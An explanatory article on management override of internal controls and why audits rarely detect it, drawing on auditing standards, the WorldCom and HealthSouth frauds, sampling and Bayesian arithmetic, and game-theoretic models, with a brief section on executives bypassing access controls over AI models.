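# Management override of internal controls and why audits rarely catch it

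## What internal controls are and what it means to override them

Management override happens when senior managers use their position to bypass an otherwise effective control for an illegitimate purpose. Suppose a company is four million dollars short of its profit target on the last night of the quarter. Its accounting system posts a manual entry of that size only if one employee prepares it, a second approves it against supporting documents and a third records it. The chief financial officer tells the second employee that the documents will follow next week and that the entry has to go in tonight. The employee approves it. With an approval on file, the system posts the entry as designed, and the company hits its target even though the documents never arrive.

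### Controls and their limits

An internal control is a rule, check or system setting that an organisation uses to keep its people and records in line with policy. A standard reference is *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), published by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private-sector body. It defines internal control as a process, run by the board, management and other staff, that gives reasonable assurance of meeting objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. Internal controls therefore extend beyond the accounts. They include a hospital's rule on who may open the drug cabinet as well as a bank's rule on who may sign a cheque.

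The three-person rule in the example is a case of separation of duties. COSO gives the example of a company that has different people initiate, approve and record manual journal entries (a journal entry is a record posted to the accounts, including adjustments made outside routine processing). The company also limits how much each job may authorise, restricts access to the ledger software, and has a senior person check the supporting documents. Separating these duties means that nobody can both make and approve a false entry without a second person's help. But the people who hold the separate duties often have the same boss.

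The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) rulebook for federal agencies, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), adapts COSO's principles and distinguishes between a control's design, implementation and operation. A control has a design deficiency if it would miss its aim even when everyone followed it. For example, a rule that requires approval only for entries of five million dollars or more will not catch an improper entry of four million. Implementation is whether the control exists and is in use. A control has a deficiency in operation if the design is sound but people do not apply it as designed, or if the person applying it lacks the necessary authority or competence. Auditors test both design and operation, usually by checking whether a sample of cases went through the required steps.

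It is not obvious where the finance chief's entry fits in this scheme. The design was reasonable, and on paper the control operated, since the right person gave the approval. GAO's wording still seems to cover the case, because an employee who cannot refuse the finance chief has only formal authority. Under that reading, though, controls at a great many companies would also fall short, since almost everyone who operates a control reports, directly or indirectly, to someone who could pressure them.

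COSO accepts management override as a limit of internal control in general. Its list of inherent limitations has separate entries for human error, management override, and collusion among managers, staff or third parties, and also includes faulty judgement, unsuitable objectives and outside events. These limitations are why internal control is said to provide "reasonable assurance", which means a high but not absolute level of confidence. COSO adds that this does not mean controls will fail often, because a control that serves more than one objective lowers the risk of missing them, and people's everyday work is directed at the same objectives. GAO states that separation of duties can reduce the risk of override but cannot absolutely prevent it, since two or more employees may act together.

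### Who is responsible for what

Management designs and runs the controls, and *AS 2401*, the US standard on fraud in financial audits, includes controls against fraud in that job. The standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The board of directors supervises management, largely through its audit committee, the group of board members that oversees financial reporting and the auditor. Internal auditors work for the company and help monitor its controls. The PCAOB's *AS 2110*, on assessing risk, requires the external auditor to ask them whether they know of any overrides and how those came about.

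External auditors come from an independent firm. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, their objective is to obtain reasonable assurance that the financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. GAO does not count them as part of an organisation's internal control system, and it holds management responsible for that system even when management adopts the auditors' advice. The managers who build the controls are therefore also the people those controls would have to stop, and the auditors get much of their information from those same managers.

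An audit opinion is one kind of attestation, an independent practitioner's written conclusion on whether a claim meets stated criteria. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the claim auditors examine is management's own assessment of whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective, and a recognised framework such as COSO's can supply the criteria. Both the controls and the audit opinion on them provide only reasonable assurance, so a clean opinion does not prove that nobody overrode the controls.

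### Override, failure, evasion and exception

COSO defines management override as "overruling prescribed policies or procedures for illegitimate purposes", where the manager hopes to profit personally or to make the organisation's performance or compliance look better than it is. The manager may be a top executive or the head of a single division. COSO's examples of motive are mostly financial, such as inflating revenue to hide a loss of market share, reaching a bonus target, lifting the company's value before a sale, or disguising a breach of a loan agreement. They also include hiding a failure to comply with the law, which need not involve the accounts.

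Override is deliberate, unlike an ordinary control failure. If the approver in the example had been tired and missed a misplaced decimal point in an entry, the control would have failed without anyone intending it. Better training or an automatic check might prevent the next such mistake, but neither would have done much to stop the finance chief, who relied on the approver to follow an instruction. The PCAOB describes overridden controls as ones that "otherwise may appear to be operating effectively", which is the main reason override is hard to detect.

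Override also differs from an employee's evasion of a control. A purchasing clerk who splits one large payment into six, each below the approval limit, has to deceive the people who operate the control. A senior manager can give those people orders. The PCAOB notes that management can direct employees to commit a fraud or solicit their help in carrying it out. If the employees know what they are helping with, the override is also collusion, so one event can fall under both of COSO's separate entries.

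An override is hardest to distinguish from an authorised exception, because both depart from the same control and the same executive may order both. COSO calls authorised exceptions "management intervention" and regards them as necessary because no process can anticipate every risk and condition. For example, if a flood closes the second approver's office on payday, the finance chief should be able to release the payroll on one signature, recording the reason and telling the audit committee.

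COSO distinguishes management intervention from management override by purpose and openness. Interventions serve a legitimate purpose and are generally overt, meaning they follow a policy or the manager discloses them to the appropriate people. Overrides usually go undocumented, and the manager means to cover them up. Only openness leaves something for an auditor to inspect, and it is an imperfect guide to purpose, because a manager can write a plausible reason for a dishonest exception, and an honest manager in a hurry can forget to write anything. Strictly, an authorised exception needs a legitimate reason, approval from someone entitled to give it, and a record. A well-meant departure with no record is not an override, but an auditor who finds it a year later has little way of knowing that. It is also harder to say who is entitled to approve an exception near the top of a company, where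 the person asking for it may be the person who grants exceptions.

Usage varies on this point. AICPA's *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), a standard from the American accountants' professional institute, warns of "improper management override", which could imply that some overrides are proper. Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Management Override*, written for local governments, defines the term more broadly than COSO does and includes the strong personality who has "too many important things to do" to follow procedures. That official may not be seeking personal gain, and under COSO's definition would not be overriding controls. Still, staff who have learned to let a busy official skip the procedures will probably let a dishonest one skip them too.

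### What the auditing standards require

Paragraph .07 of the PCAOB's AS 2401 gives the usual account of why fraud happens. Three conditions are generally present: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way for those involved to rationalise the act. Its examples of opportunity are absent controls, ineffective controls, and management's ability to override controls. A company can therefore repair every weak control and still leave management able to override them. The *Application and Other Explanatory Material* from the AUASB, Australia's national standard-setter, treats opportunity as partly a matter of perception, since it may exist when someone in a position of trust believes that controls can be overridden.

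The PCAOB says in paragraph .08 that management has a "unique ability" to commit fraud because it is often in a position to manipulate the accounting records, directly or indirectly, and that override can occur in unpredictable ways. In paragraph .57, the PCAOB says auditors should therefore carry out procedures aimed specifically at override, covering journal entries, accounting estimates and unusual transactions.

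The international rules will soon change in form, but hardly on this principle. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) takes effect for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, which for a company that reports by calendar year means the 2027 audit. IAASA, the Irish audit regulator, has proposed a national version that reproduces the international text with local additions, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 240 and Conforming Amendments and Consequential Amendments* (2026). Its paragraph 40 requires the auditor to treat override as a risk of material misstatement due to fraud "irrespective of the auditor's assessment" of that risk. The auditor must place the risk at the level of the financial statements as a whole, since a chief executive who can override one control can probably override others, and then determine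 whether it also affects particular accounts. Paragraph 47 likewise makes the response compulsory. IAASA also explains that managers' fraud is harder to detect than employees' fraud because managers can override the controls meant to prevent similar frauds by other employees.

Auditing standards treat override more strictly than improper revenue recognition (booking sales too early, or booking sales that never happened), although accountants often say that auditors presume both fraud risks in every audit. In AS 2110, the PCAOB tells auditors to "presume" a fraud risk in revenue, but says that the fraud risks they identify "should include" override. Under paragraph .83 of AS 2401, an auditor who concludes that revenue is not a fraud risk at a particular company must document the reasons. The PCAOB has no matching provision for an auditor who thinks override is not a risk. The international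 standard makes the same distinction. It presumes a fraud risk in revenue, and in a fact sheet on the revision, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, the IAASB stresses that auditors may rebut that presumption only in limited circumstances. "Presumption" is therefore a little weak as a name for the rule on override, because no evidence can rebut it.

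Standard-setters briefly give two reasons, that management's position is unique and that override is unpredictable. A fuller argument comes from considering what evidence a rebuttal would need. If a company's whole income is a fixed monthly rent from one independent tenant, the auditor can read the lease, write to the tenant and look at the bank statements, and may reasonably conclude that there is little room to falsify revenue. Comparable evidence is hard to find for override. Good controls do not help, because override bypasses them. Clean records help little, since managers may be able to alter them. The auditor cannot rely on the managers' reputation for honesty, because the PCAOB tells audit teams to set aside any prior belief that management is honest. The absence of known overrides does not help either, because one would expect it from both honest managers and competent dishonest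 ones.

An auditor has no good way to rule out override in advance, which is a reason to do some work on it in every audit, even though none of this shows that override is likely at any given company. But if every audit file lists override as a risk, listing it gives the auditor no information about the particular client, and the work may become a ritual. The standards partly address this problem. The Irish standard requires auditors to decide whether a company needs more than the compulsory procedures. The PCAOB says that controls over override may matter most at smaller companies, where senior managers perform many of the controls themselves, and that such a company might rely on closer oversight by its audit committee.

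### Why the question reaches AI companies

AI companies also use controls of this kind to protect their models. A developer may limit who on its staff can use, change or copy a powerful model, or run it without safeguards or logging. Many of these restrictions are what GAO calls logical access controls, which confine each user to the functions that the job requires. The engineers and security staff who set the permissions ultimately report to executives who can promote or dismiss them. A chief executive who wants an unlogged copy of a model may be able to get one just by asking the administrator. An outsider asked to attest that leaders cannot do this, or have not done it, faces the same chain of command as the auditor of the four-million-dollar entry. Financial auditing standards would cover the chief executive's request only if it led to a misstatement in the accounts. COSO's definition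 of override could cover it if the purpose was illegitimate and the company kept telling outsiders that its restrictions were in force.

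## How executives override controls and hide it

The simplest way for an executive to override a control is to have a subordinate do it, for example by asking an administrator for an unlogged copy of a model. Executives can also use their own access to a system, change the rule that a control enforces, or act at a point that the controls do not reach. Each method leaves a different record and is visible to different people.

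### Ways around a control

When an executive orders a subordinate to act, as with the four-million-dollar entry, the control records an ordinary transaction, and the executive's name may not appear. Subordinates are the most likely to notice, since they know where the instruction came from. Many examples come from WorldCom, an American telecommunications company that went bankrupt in 2002. Three directors new to its board, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), investigated and found in *Report of Investigation* that the company's accountants often posted entries of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars supported only by a spoken instruction, an e-mail or a Post-it note. After a senior employee in one division refused to reduce costs without support, the company's controller (its head of accounting), David Myers, threatened to fly in from Mississippi and book the entry himself.

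If Myers had done so, he would have used his own system privileges, and the log would have shown a valid user doing something that user was allowed to do. If an executive can use an assistant's login, the executive's name may not appear in the log at all. An administrator who reviews powerful accounts could notice, as could a colleague who knows that the person named does not normally do this work. The PCAOB's list of warning signs includes entries by people who do not usually make them. Mark Abide, WorldCom's director of property accounting, rarely entered and approved entries himself, but in August 2001 he did so to move $544 million of improperly recorded costs out of an account that the external auditors were about to test. He turned the sum into ten assets of exactly $54.4 million each. Senior officers can also use their authority to block others' access to a system. Myers told the employee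 in charge of the accounting system's security not to let internal auditors see the area that held head-office adjustments, and the employee complied.

An executive can also leave a control running but change what it checks. Suppose a company's software flags every manual entry above five million dollars for review. If the finance chief has the limit raised to ten million on the last day of the quarter, or has one user exempted, the report shows full compliance because no entry broke the rule as it stood that day. The person who changed the setting knows about it, and anyone who compares the old and new settings could find out.

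By the middle of 2001, improper entries at WorldCom had pushed one category of costs well below budget, and a director who compared the two figures might have asked why. In September the budget group was told to cut that year's budget for those costs retroactively by $2.7 billion, which eliminated the gap. The group was used to adjustments from senior management, but Beresford and colleagues say it was unusual for one to apply retroactively to so long a period.

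Some adjustments bypass the controls over journal entries. A company turns its ledger into published accounts by combining reports from its subsidiaries, reclassifying items and editing drafts. The PCAOB warns that people can make adjustments at this stage without a formal journal entry, for example by posting them directly to a draft of the financial statements. If a finance chief raises the sales figure in the draft by four million dollars, there is no journal entry to check. Someone who compares the draft with the ledger could notice the difference, and perhaps so could a division head who remembers what the division sold.

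### Concealment

An executive may override a control in a few minutes but can spend years hiding it. The PCAOB says that people engaged in fraud typically withhold evidence, misrepresent facts when asked, or falsify documents. It also says that audits rarely involve authenticating documents and that auditors are not trained to do it.

WorldCom's managers repeatedly refused to give their external auditor, Arthur Andersen, access to the computerised general ledger, where most of the improper head-office entries were easy to see. The chief executive Bernard Ebbers, the chief financial officer Scott Sullivan and Myers still signed quarterly letters assuring Andersen that it had received all the financial records. Andersen knew this was untrue because it had been refused the ledger, but it apparently did not tell the audit committee.

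Managers also gave Andersen altered documents. The company's monthly revenue report had a schedule called "Corporate Unallocated", where head office booked many of its adjustments. For the third quarter of 2001 the schedule showed $299 million, but the version prepared for Andersen showed $88 million, because staff had moved the other $211 million into the sales regions' figures. They also spread the money over three months so September no longer stood out. Stephanie Scott, the vice president who supplied the report, told Beresford and colleagues that the items belonged in the regions. The staff who made the changes said the purpose was to avoid questions from Andersen, and e-mails from the time refer to a "Special MonRev" (monthly revenue).

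False explanations are more convincing when several people give the same one. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may hear a consistent but misleading account from more than one person in a company and take it as confirmation. When WorldCom employees objected that head office had left their division with too little set aside for its bills, managers told them that the company as a whole had enough. By early 2002 Andersen's own engagement manager was giving WorldCom's head of internal audit the same answer, and the investigators found no sign that Andersen had tested it. Some people who repeat a false explanation believe it, which may well make them more persuasive.

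Executives sometimes get help from outside the company too. Auditors often write to a customer to confirm how much it owes, because a reply from an outsider is usually better evidence than the company's own records. The PCAOB notes that a third party colluding with management may send back a false confirmation. WorldCom didn't need outside help for its largest entries because they moved costs between its own accounts, which left nothing for an outsider to confirm.

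### WorldCom

WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the fees it paid to carry calls and data over other companies' networks. Investors watched these costs as a share of revenue, and the company reported a steady 42 percent when the true figure was typically above 50 percent. In 1999 and 2000 it lowered its reported line costs by releasing about $3.3 billion from accruals, amounts set aside for bills expected later, and by the end of 2000 it had little left to release.

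From early 2001, at Sullivan's direction, the accountants recorded line costs as assets. As the US Department of Justice explained in its WorldCom indictment, moving an expense into capital assets lowers operating expenses and raises net income by the amount moved. The company charges the cost against income over several accounting periods instead. This is the correct treatment for a new cable, but line costs were running expenses, and WorldCom's own policy prohibited capitalising them. Over five quarters, the entries totalled about $3.5 billion.

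| Quarter | Line costs moved to assets | How the entry reached the books |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2001 | $544 million | A manager in General Accounting posted it on the instructions of Troy Normand, a director there |
| Second, 2001 | $560 million | Betty Vinson of General Accounting posted it |
| Third, 2001 | $743 million | Myers gave the amount to another department on a Post-it note, and General Accounting booked it |
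| Fourth, 2001 | $841 million | Vinson posted it after staff in Property Accounting would not |
| First, 2002 | $818 million | Vinson posted it after Normand would not pass on the order and Abide would not book it |

Without these entries, WorldCom would have reported a pre-tax loss in three of the five quarters. In the fourth quarter of 2001, for example, it reported a profit of $401 million instead of a loss of $440 million.

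In July 2000 a manager suggested treating the cost of unused network capacity as an asset. Myers and Buddy Yates, the director of General Accounting, rejected the idea because they could find no support for it in the accounting rules. Nine months later both men were helping to do much the same thing, which makes it hard to call this an honest disagreement about accounting. Ebbers's role is less clear. Sullivan said that Ebbers knew, but Beresford and colleagues had no direct evidence of it and could not interview Ebbers, Sullivan, Myers or Yates.

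The entries were simple to post, but they affected other departments. Capital spending at WorldCom normally required an Authorization for Expenditure form, and these "assets" had none, so Property Accounting had to add them to its records by hand. Capital Reporting had to report spending that nobody had authorised. Its staff called the entries "non-cash adjustments" and kept two versions of their monthly report, one with the entries and one without. Suppliers may have noticed something too, since sales representatives from the equipment maker Nortel asked why they were not getting their share of WorldCom's reported spending.

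Internal audit came close to finding the entries in late 2001. During a review of capital spending, it received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion, about a third of the company's capital spending for the first three quarters, to "Corporate". An audit manager, Glyn Smith, asked what projects this covered. Shortly afterwards someone removed most of the amount from the chart, and the final audit report had a footnote saying the figure excluded line costs. The team was examining operations, not the accounts. One employee said the department did not want to be seen digging in Sullivan's "backyard", because it reported to him.

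The auditors returned to the subject in May 2002, the month after Ebbers resigned. Sanjeev Sethi, who ran Capital Reporting, told them a mismatch between two sets of figures came partly from "prepaid capacity" entries of about $800 million a quarter. He said he did not understand the entries, and Abide said much the same, but both knew considerably more than they said. Sullivan asked Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, to postpone the work. She refused and took the matter to a member of the audit committee and to KPMG, which had replaced Andersen.

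One of Cooper's managers, Gene Morse, got access to the journal-entry system and quickly found the entries, which were very large and in round amounts. On 17 June Cooper and Smith went to Vinson, who said Yates or Myers would have the supporting documents. Yates sent Cooper and Smith to Myers, who told them he had no support for the entries and was not going to create any. WorldCom announced the misstatement eight days later.

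### HealthSouth

In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued HealthSouth, an American healthcare company with more than 1,800 facilities, and its founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, senior officers showed Scrushy each quarter how actual earnings compared with Wall Street's expectations, and if earnings fell short, he told the officers to "fix it". Accounting staff then held what they called "family meetings" to choose the false entries. The SEC alleged that HealthSouth had overstated its pre-tax earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999, and that for 2001 it reported $434 million when the real figure was $9 million.

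To raise reported income, staff mostly reduced "contractual adjustment", an account for the estimated difference between what a facility bills and what insurers will pay. A smaller deduction means higher revenue, and because the account consists of estimates, there are few documents to check. To balance these entries, staff recorded equipment and other fixed assets that did not exist, listed at many facilities as "AP Summary". By the third quarter of 2002, the fake assets totaled about $800 million, or 10 percent of the company's reported assets.

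The SEC alleged that HealthSouth knew its auditors questioned additions to fixed assets at a facility only above a certain dollar threshold, and that it deliberately kept its false entries below that threshold. The complaint doesn't specify the threshold. HealthSouth had so many facilities that the amount at each could be modest. An even spread of $800 million over 1,800 facilities would be about $440,000 each. Staff also allegedly varied the amounts, because identical increases everywhere would have looked suspicious.

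According to the complaint, the auditors questioned one fictitious addition during the audit for 2000. Staff altered a genuine invoice for a purchase of similar size at another facility and gave it to them. When the auditors asked for a facility's list of fixed assets, staff replaced "AP Summary" with the name of a specific asset, left the amount unchanged and printed a new list.

Guilty pleas later confirmed the core of this account. The Department of Justice said that five accounting officers had admitted conspiring to fill a "gap" between true earnings and Wall Street's expectations. James Greenwood, the subcommittee's chairman, said at a hearing that 15 former officers had pleaded guilty (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth*, 2004). They included all five people who had served as chief financial officer.

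The pleas do not settle Scrushy's role. Greenwood said every finance chief had sworn that Scrushy directed them to falsify the accounts, but Scrushy maintained his innocence, and a criminal court acquitted him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Throws Out Fraud Claims Against HealthSouth’s Ex-CEO*. The SEC continued its civil case, eventually alleging a $2.6 billion fraud between 1996 and 2002. Scrushy had to pay $81 million in disgorgement (the return of improper gains) and civil penalties, according to the SEC's *Richard M. Scrushy*. Whatever Scrushy's role, HealthSouth is a case of senior management overriding controls, because the finance chiefs admitted their own part.

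### A pending case

In June 2026, US officials announced the indictment of the former chief financial officer of Maccaferri Canada, a construction-industry company. She is accused of editing other executives' e-mails to create approvals for her own benefits and pay, according to Dabu (2026), *CFO allegedly edited executives’ emails to give herself employee benefits, compensation*. She faces charges of fraud and identity theft, but an indictment does not establish that she did any of this.

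If the allegation is true, anyone who checked for an approval would have found one that appeared to come from the right people, and the executives whose e-mails she changed would have been best placed to notice. This may be closer to evading controls than overriding them, though people probably question a finance chief's paperwork less than a clerk's.

### Controls that existed and people who knew

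Both WorldCom and HealthSouth had formal controls. WorldCom had an approval process for capital spending, a policy against capitalising line costs, an internal audit department and an audit committee. HealthSouth had a compliance officer, internal auditors and a fraud hotline.

Neither company, however, had a sound system for its executives to override. Beresford and colleagues called the controls in WorldCom's financial system "sorely deficient", and a department that posted $500 million on the basis of a one-page note had hardly any control over such entries. At the HealthSouth hearing, Representative Diana DeGette described a "breathtaking lack of internal controls". She said that Scrushy had barred the internal auditors, who reported to him, from looking at the corporate books, and that the audit committee met only once in 2001. Override is difficult to separate from weak controls when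 the same executives bypass the controls and keep them weak.

Subordinates at both companies knew, or at least suspected, what executives were doing. By the second quarter of 2001, WorldCom employees were telling each other that the entries worried them. Yet the investigators learned of only two complaints about unethical accounting that reached the human resources department. The company acted on neither, and both employees who complained left soon afterwards. Some staff assumed that Sullivan, who was highly regarded, had found a legitimate reason for the entries. Others feared for their jobs, and Sethi worried that losing his would put his immigration status at risk. Property Accounting staff saw little point in going to internal audit because they understood that it reported to Sullivan.

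One HealthSouth employee reported her suspicions three years before the fraud became public, but according to Greenwood the compliance officer had the case closed. Greenwood also said that several employees avoided the hotline because they feared that the company's security staff monitored it. Even the finance chiefs described themselves as frightened subordinates. *keeping secrets* (2005), an article on Scrushy's trial, quotes one of them as testifying that Scrushy "managed greatly by fear and intimidation".

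Some people at WorldCom refused to take part, which made the fraud more awkward to carry out, but management needed only one willing person for each step. Brian Higgins, a manager in Capital Reporting, would not allocate the false spending to the company's lines of business for the last two quarters of the fraud, so his boss, Sethi, did it himself. A staff accountant in Property Accounting refused to assign the final $818 million to particular assets and objected when her managers looked for another analyst to do it. Her supervisor eventually did it.

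## Why testing controls does not reveal an override

The controls at WorldCom and HealthSouth were so poor that an auditor who tested them thoroughly would probably have found many problems. Override is harder to detect at a company with good controls. The auditor tests them and concludes that they work, which is true for everyone except the executive who overrode them.

### The steps of a control test

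Suppose the company with the four-million-dollar entry posts 40,000 manual journal entries a year, and its finance chief pushed through four false ones. An auditor tests the rule that a second employee must check each entry against supporting documents before approving it.

The auditor starts by finding out how the control works. The PCAOB says a walkthrough is often the most effective way to do this. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin into the accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff, and questions the staff at each important step. The employee who approved the finance chief's entry will probably describe the rule correctly. Whether the employee also mentions the night the finance chief rushed an entry through depends on what the auditor asks and whether the employee has the courage to bring it up.

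The auditor then judges the control's design. Under paragraph .42 of AS 2201, this means asking whether the control would work if suitable people operated it as prescribed. An override occurs when someone does not operate the control as prescribed, so a control can pass this part of the test and still be easy to override.

Next the auditor defines the population, the full list of cases to sample from. For journal entries this is usually an extract from the accounting system, which the company's own staff may run. Some overrides never get onto the list. One example is Cendant, an American company whose fraud came to light in 1998. According to Cullinan and Sutton's *Defrauding the Public Interest*, managers put false figures for subsidiaries into the spreadsheets that combined the group's accounts, but left the correct balances in the subsidiaries' own ledgers. An auditor could have tested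 every entry in those ledgers without finding the false figures.

To check a population of journal entries for gaps, the auditor can add all the entries in the extract to the opening balances, see whether the total matches the closing balances, and then compare the ledger with the published accounts. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025), a law firm's summary of guidance from the regulator's staff, lists failure to test the completeness of the journal-entry population among the common deficiencies in audits. The guidance, the PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, is for auditors of smaller public companies.

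The dates a test covers also matter. Auditors may test a control some months before year-end and then update the result. Where the risk looks low, the PCAOB accepts that asking staff whether anything has changed may be enough for the update. But the PCAOB also notes that fraudulent entries often come at the end of a reporting period. Auditors must evaluate the year-end reporting process separately, which partly addresses this problem, but a September test of a routine control is still weak evidence about what happened at the end of December.

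The auditor now draws a random sample of, say, 60 entries and will almost certainly miss all four false ones. Even if the sample includes one, testing may not expose it. AS 2201 ranks the kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, as asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and re-performing the control. Re-performance here means comparing the amount with the supporting documents and confirming that the approver had the authority to approve it. The approval is genuine, and although the documents did not exist that night, someone may have produced some by the time the auditor arrives, which may be months later. Auditors rarely authenticate documents, and the PCAOB mentions falsified electronic approvals as well as forged signatures.

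The evidence also tends to come from the people whose work the auditor is testing. The employee who approved an entry may be the one who gives the auditor the file. Paragraph .10 of AS 2401 warns that people who collude may give an auditor false evidence that controls have been operating effectively. AS 2201 lets auditors use testing done by internal auditors and other company staff, but not by anyone with a low degree of objectivity. An internal auditor who reports to the finance chief may be much less objective about the finance chief than about a payroll clerk.

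If the documents are still missing, the auditor has found a deviation from the control, but has not necessarily recognised an override. Companies sometimes lose documents, and the PCAOB accepts that an individual control can count as effective without working every time. A good auditor would ask who had wanted the entry posted, but a less curious one might blame carelessness for one missing file in 60. Auditors also overlook deviations. In a 1990 study by Waggoner, cited by Cullinan and Sutton, the average auditor found only 59 percent of the cases in which staff had not followed a control.

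If the sample contains few or no deviations, the auditor will conclude that the control is effective. That is reasonable in this example, since the rule worked for 39,996 of the 40,000 entries, but the auditor has learned nothing about the other four.

### The odds of drawing a false entry

If a population has N entries, of which K are false, and the auditor draws n of them at random, the probability that the sample contains at least one false entry is

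1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of possible samples of n entries from N. The fraction is the share of those samples with only genuine entries, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one false entry.

If 4 of a year's 40,000 entries are false, an auditor who randomly samples 60 has about a 0.6 percent chance of drawing at least one of them. That is roughly four times the 0.15 percent chance (60 in 40,000) of selecting any particular false entry. To have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one, the auditor would need to sample roughly 21,000 entries, more than half of the year's total.

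A sample of 60 is good at finding rules that people often break. If staff had broken the rule for 5 percent of entries, or 2,000 of them, a sample of 60 would include at least one of those entries about 95 percent of the time. But an executive who needs to change a profit figure once a quarter doesn't have to break the rule often.

The formula gives only the chance of drawing a false entry, which the auditor must still recognise. If auditors notice 59 percent of the deviations they examine, as in Waggoner's study, the chance of catching the entry falls from 0.6 percent to about 0.35 percent. An entry that an executive has disguised is presumably harder to notice than an ordinary slip.

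Software can now examine all 40,000 entries, which removes the sampling problem but not the other two. A false entry with regular paperwork may still look regular to a program. And if the executive made the adjustment outside the ledger, it is not among the entries the auditor has, so examining all 40,000 would not reveal it.

Auditors can improve their chances of finding a false entry by picking entries with suspicious features instead of drawing them at random. But this goes beyond testing the approval rule and is a substantive procedure (a direct check of the transactions themselves).

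### How much a clean report should reassure

A clean report is still some evidence that no override took place, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Let p be the probability of an override before the audit and d the probability that the audit detects an override if there is one. Assume that the auditor never raises a false alarm. The probability that there was an override despite a clean report is then

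p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator is the chance that an override occurs and the audit misses it, and the denominator is the chance of a clean report for any reason. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies had an override during the year, so that p is 10 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Share of overrides detected | Clean reports | Clean reports that hide an override | Probability of override after a clean report |
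|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 995 | 95 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |

In the first row, someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance of override before reading the clean report should think there is a 9.5 percent chance afterwards. With the random sample of 60, the detection rate is 0.6 percent and the probability falls only to 9.9 percent. False alarms would make a clean report even less informative, because some honest companies would fail to get one.

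So the value of a clean report depends heavily on the detection rate, which is hard to measure because nobody can count the overrides that stay hidden. The report's wording doesn't reveal the rate either, since an auditor with a 5 percent chance of detecting an override and one with a 90 percent chance could both sign the same opinion.

### What a passed test does to the rest of the audit

A successful control test can also reduce the work that might have found the override. The reasoning comes from the audit risk model, which Cook (1996), in *Signalling Game Models of the Auditing Process*, sets out as a multiplication:

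audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement would arise if there were no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls fail to prevent or detect such a misstatement, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's direct checks then miss it. The auditor picks a tolerable audit risk, estimates the first two risks and works out how thorough the direct checks must be.

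Suppose an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 percent and cautiously sets inherent risk at 100 percent. Control tests go well, so the auditor sets control risk at 20 percent. Detection risk can then be as high as 25 percent, because 100 percent × 20 percent × 25 percent is 5 percent. But if the finance chief can override the controls at will, control risk for the finance chief's own entries is 100 percent. The true audit risk for those entries is then 25 percent, five times what the auditor meant to accept. It may be higher still, because direct checks that catch errors well do not always catch fraud well, as the PCAOB warns in paragraph .12 of AS 2401.

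Cook points out that the auditor assigns all the values in this model, so the result is no better than those judgements. The error here is in the control risk value rather than the multiplication, because the auditor measured that risk on ordinary staff and applied it to someone the controls do not bind.

The standards limit this danger by setting a minimum level of direct testing for journal entries. Auditors can ordinarily do less direct testing when control risk is low, but under paragraph .61 of AS 2401 they should select and test specific entries directly even when the controls over entries are operating effectively. This rule would make little sense if control tests could reveal override.

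Cullinan and Sutton observed that large audit firms in the late 1990s were replacing direct tests of transactions with reviews of their clients' systems. They examined 72 financial-statement frauds from the SEC's enforcement releases of 1998 and 1999 and found that senior managers were responsible for more than 90 percent of them. They argued that a junior employee's fraud has to get past the controls, the managers and the auditor, whereas a chief executive's has to get past only the audit committee and the auditor. They also described a demonstration of software meant to audit a company continuously. It ran on the client's own system, and the presenter admitted that the client could turn it off.

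### Managers who anticipate the audit

The sampling formula treats false entries as if they were randomly distributed in the population, but a manager who wants to hide an entry chooses where to put it. The economist Dassiou argues that it is naive to assume an audit will not affect fraud, even though it will not affect how a client makes honest mistakes. HealthSouth's staff, for example, allegedly kept false entries below the amount that its auditors questioned.

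Game theory is the usual tool for studying decisions of this kind, where each side's best choice depends on the other's. Cook credits Fellingham and Newman (1985) with the first such model of a manager and an auditor during an audit. The manager chooses how much effort to put into maintaining the controls, and low effort makes errors more likely. The auditor chooses whether to pay to observe that effort, and then whether to qualify the audit report, which means stating a reservation about the accounts. Each tries to keep its own expected costs down.

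Fellingham and Newman looked for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. In any equilibrium where both sides follow a fixed course, the auditor does not pay to observe the manager's effort, because the auditor can work out the effort level and save the cost of looking. For some costs, the only equilibrium has both sides choosing at random between their options, with particular probabilities.

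Their model is about effort, not fraud, but a simple game with invented numbers can illustrate the same logic for override. A manager gains 10 from an override that stays hidden and loses 40 if the auditor finds it. An in-depth check costs the auditor 1 and always finds an override, while missing one costs the auditor 20. The manager will always override if the auditor never checks, and never override if the auditor always checks, in which case the checks waste money. In the only equilibrium, the auditor checks 20 percent of the time and the manager overrides 5 percent of the time. At those rates, the manager's expected gain from an override (80 percent of 10) equals the expected loss (20 percent of 40), and the auditor's expected saving from a check (5 percent of 20) equals its cost.

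Now suppose the check catches only half of the overrides it looks for. The manager overrides 10 percent of the time instead of 5, and the auditor has to check 40 percent of the time instead of 20. A weaker test misses more overrides and also encourages more of them. If managers know how good the audit is, the starting probability of an override depends partly on the detection rate, so it isn't fixed at 10 percent as the calculation with Bayes' rule assumed.

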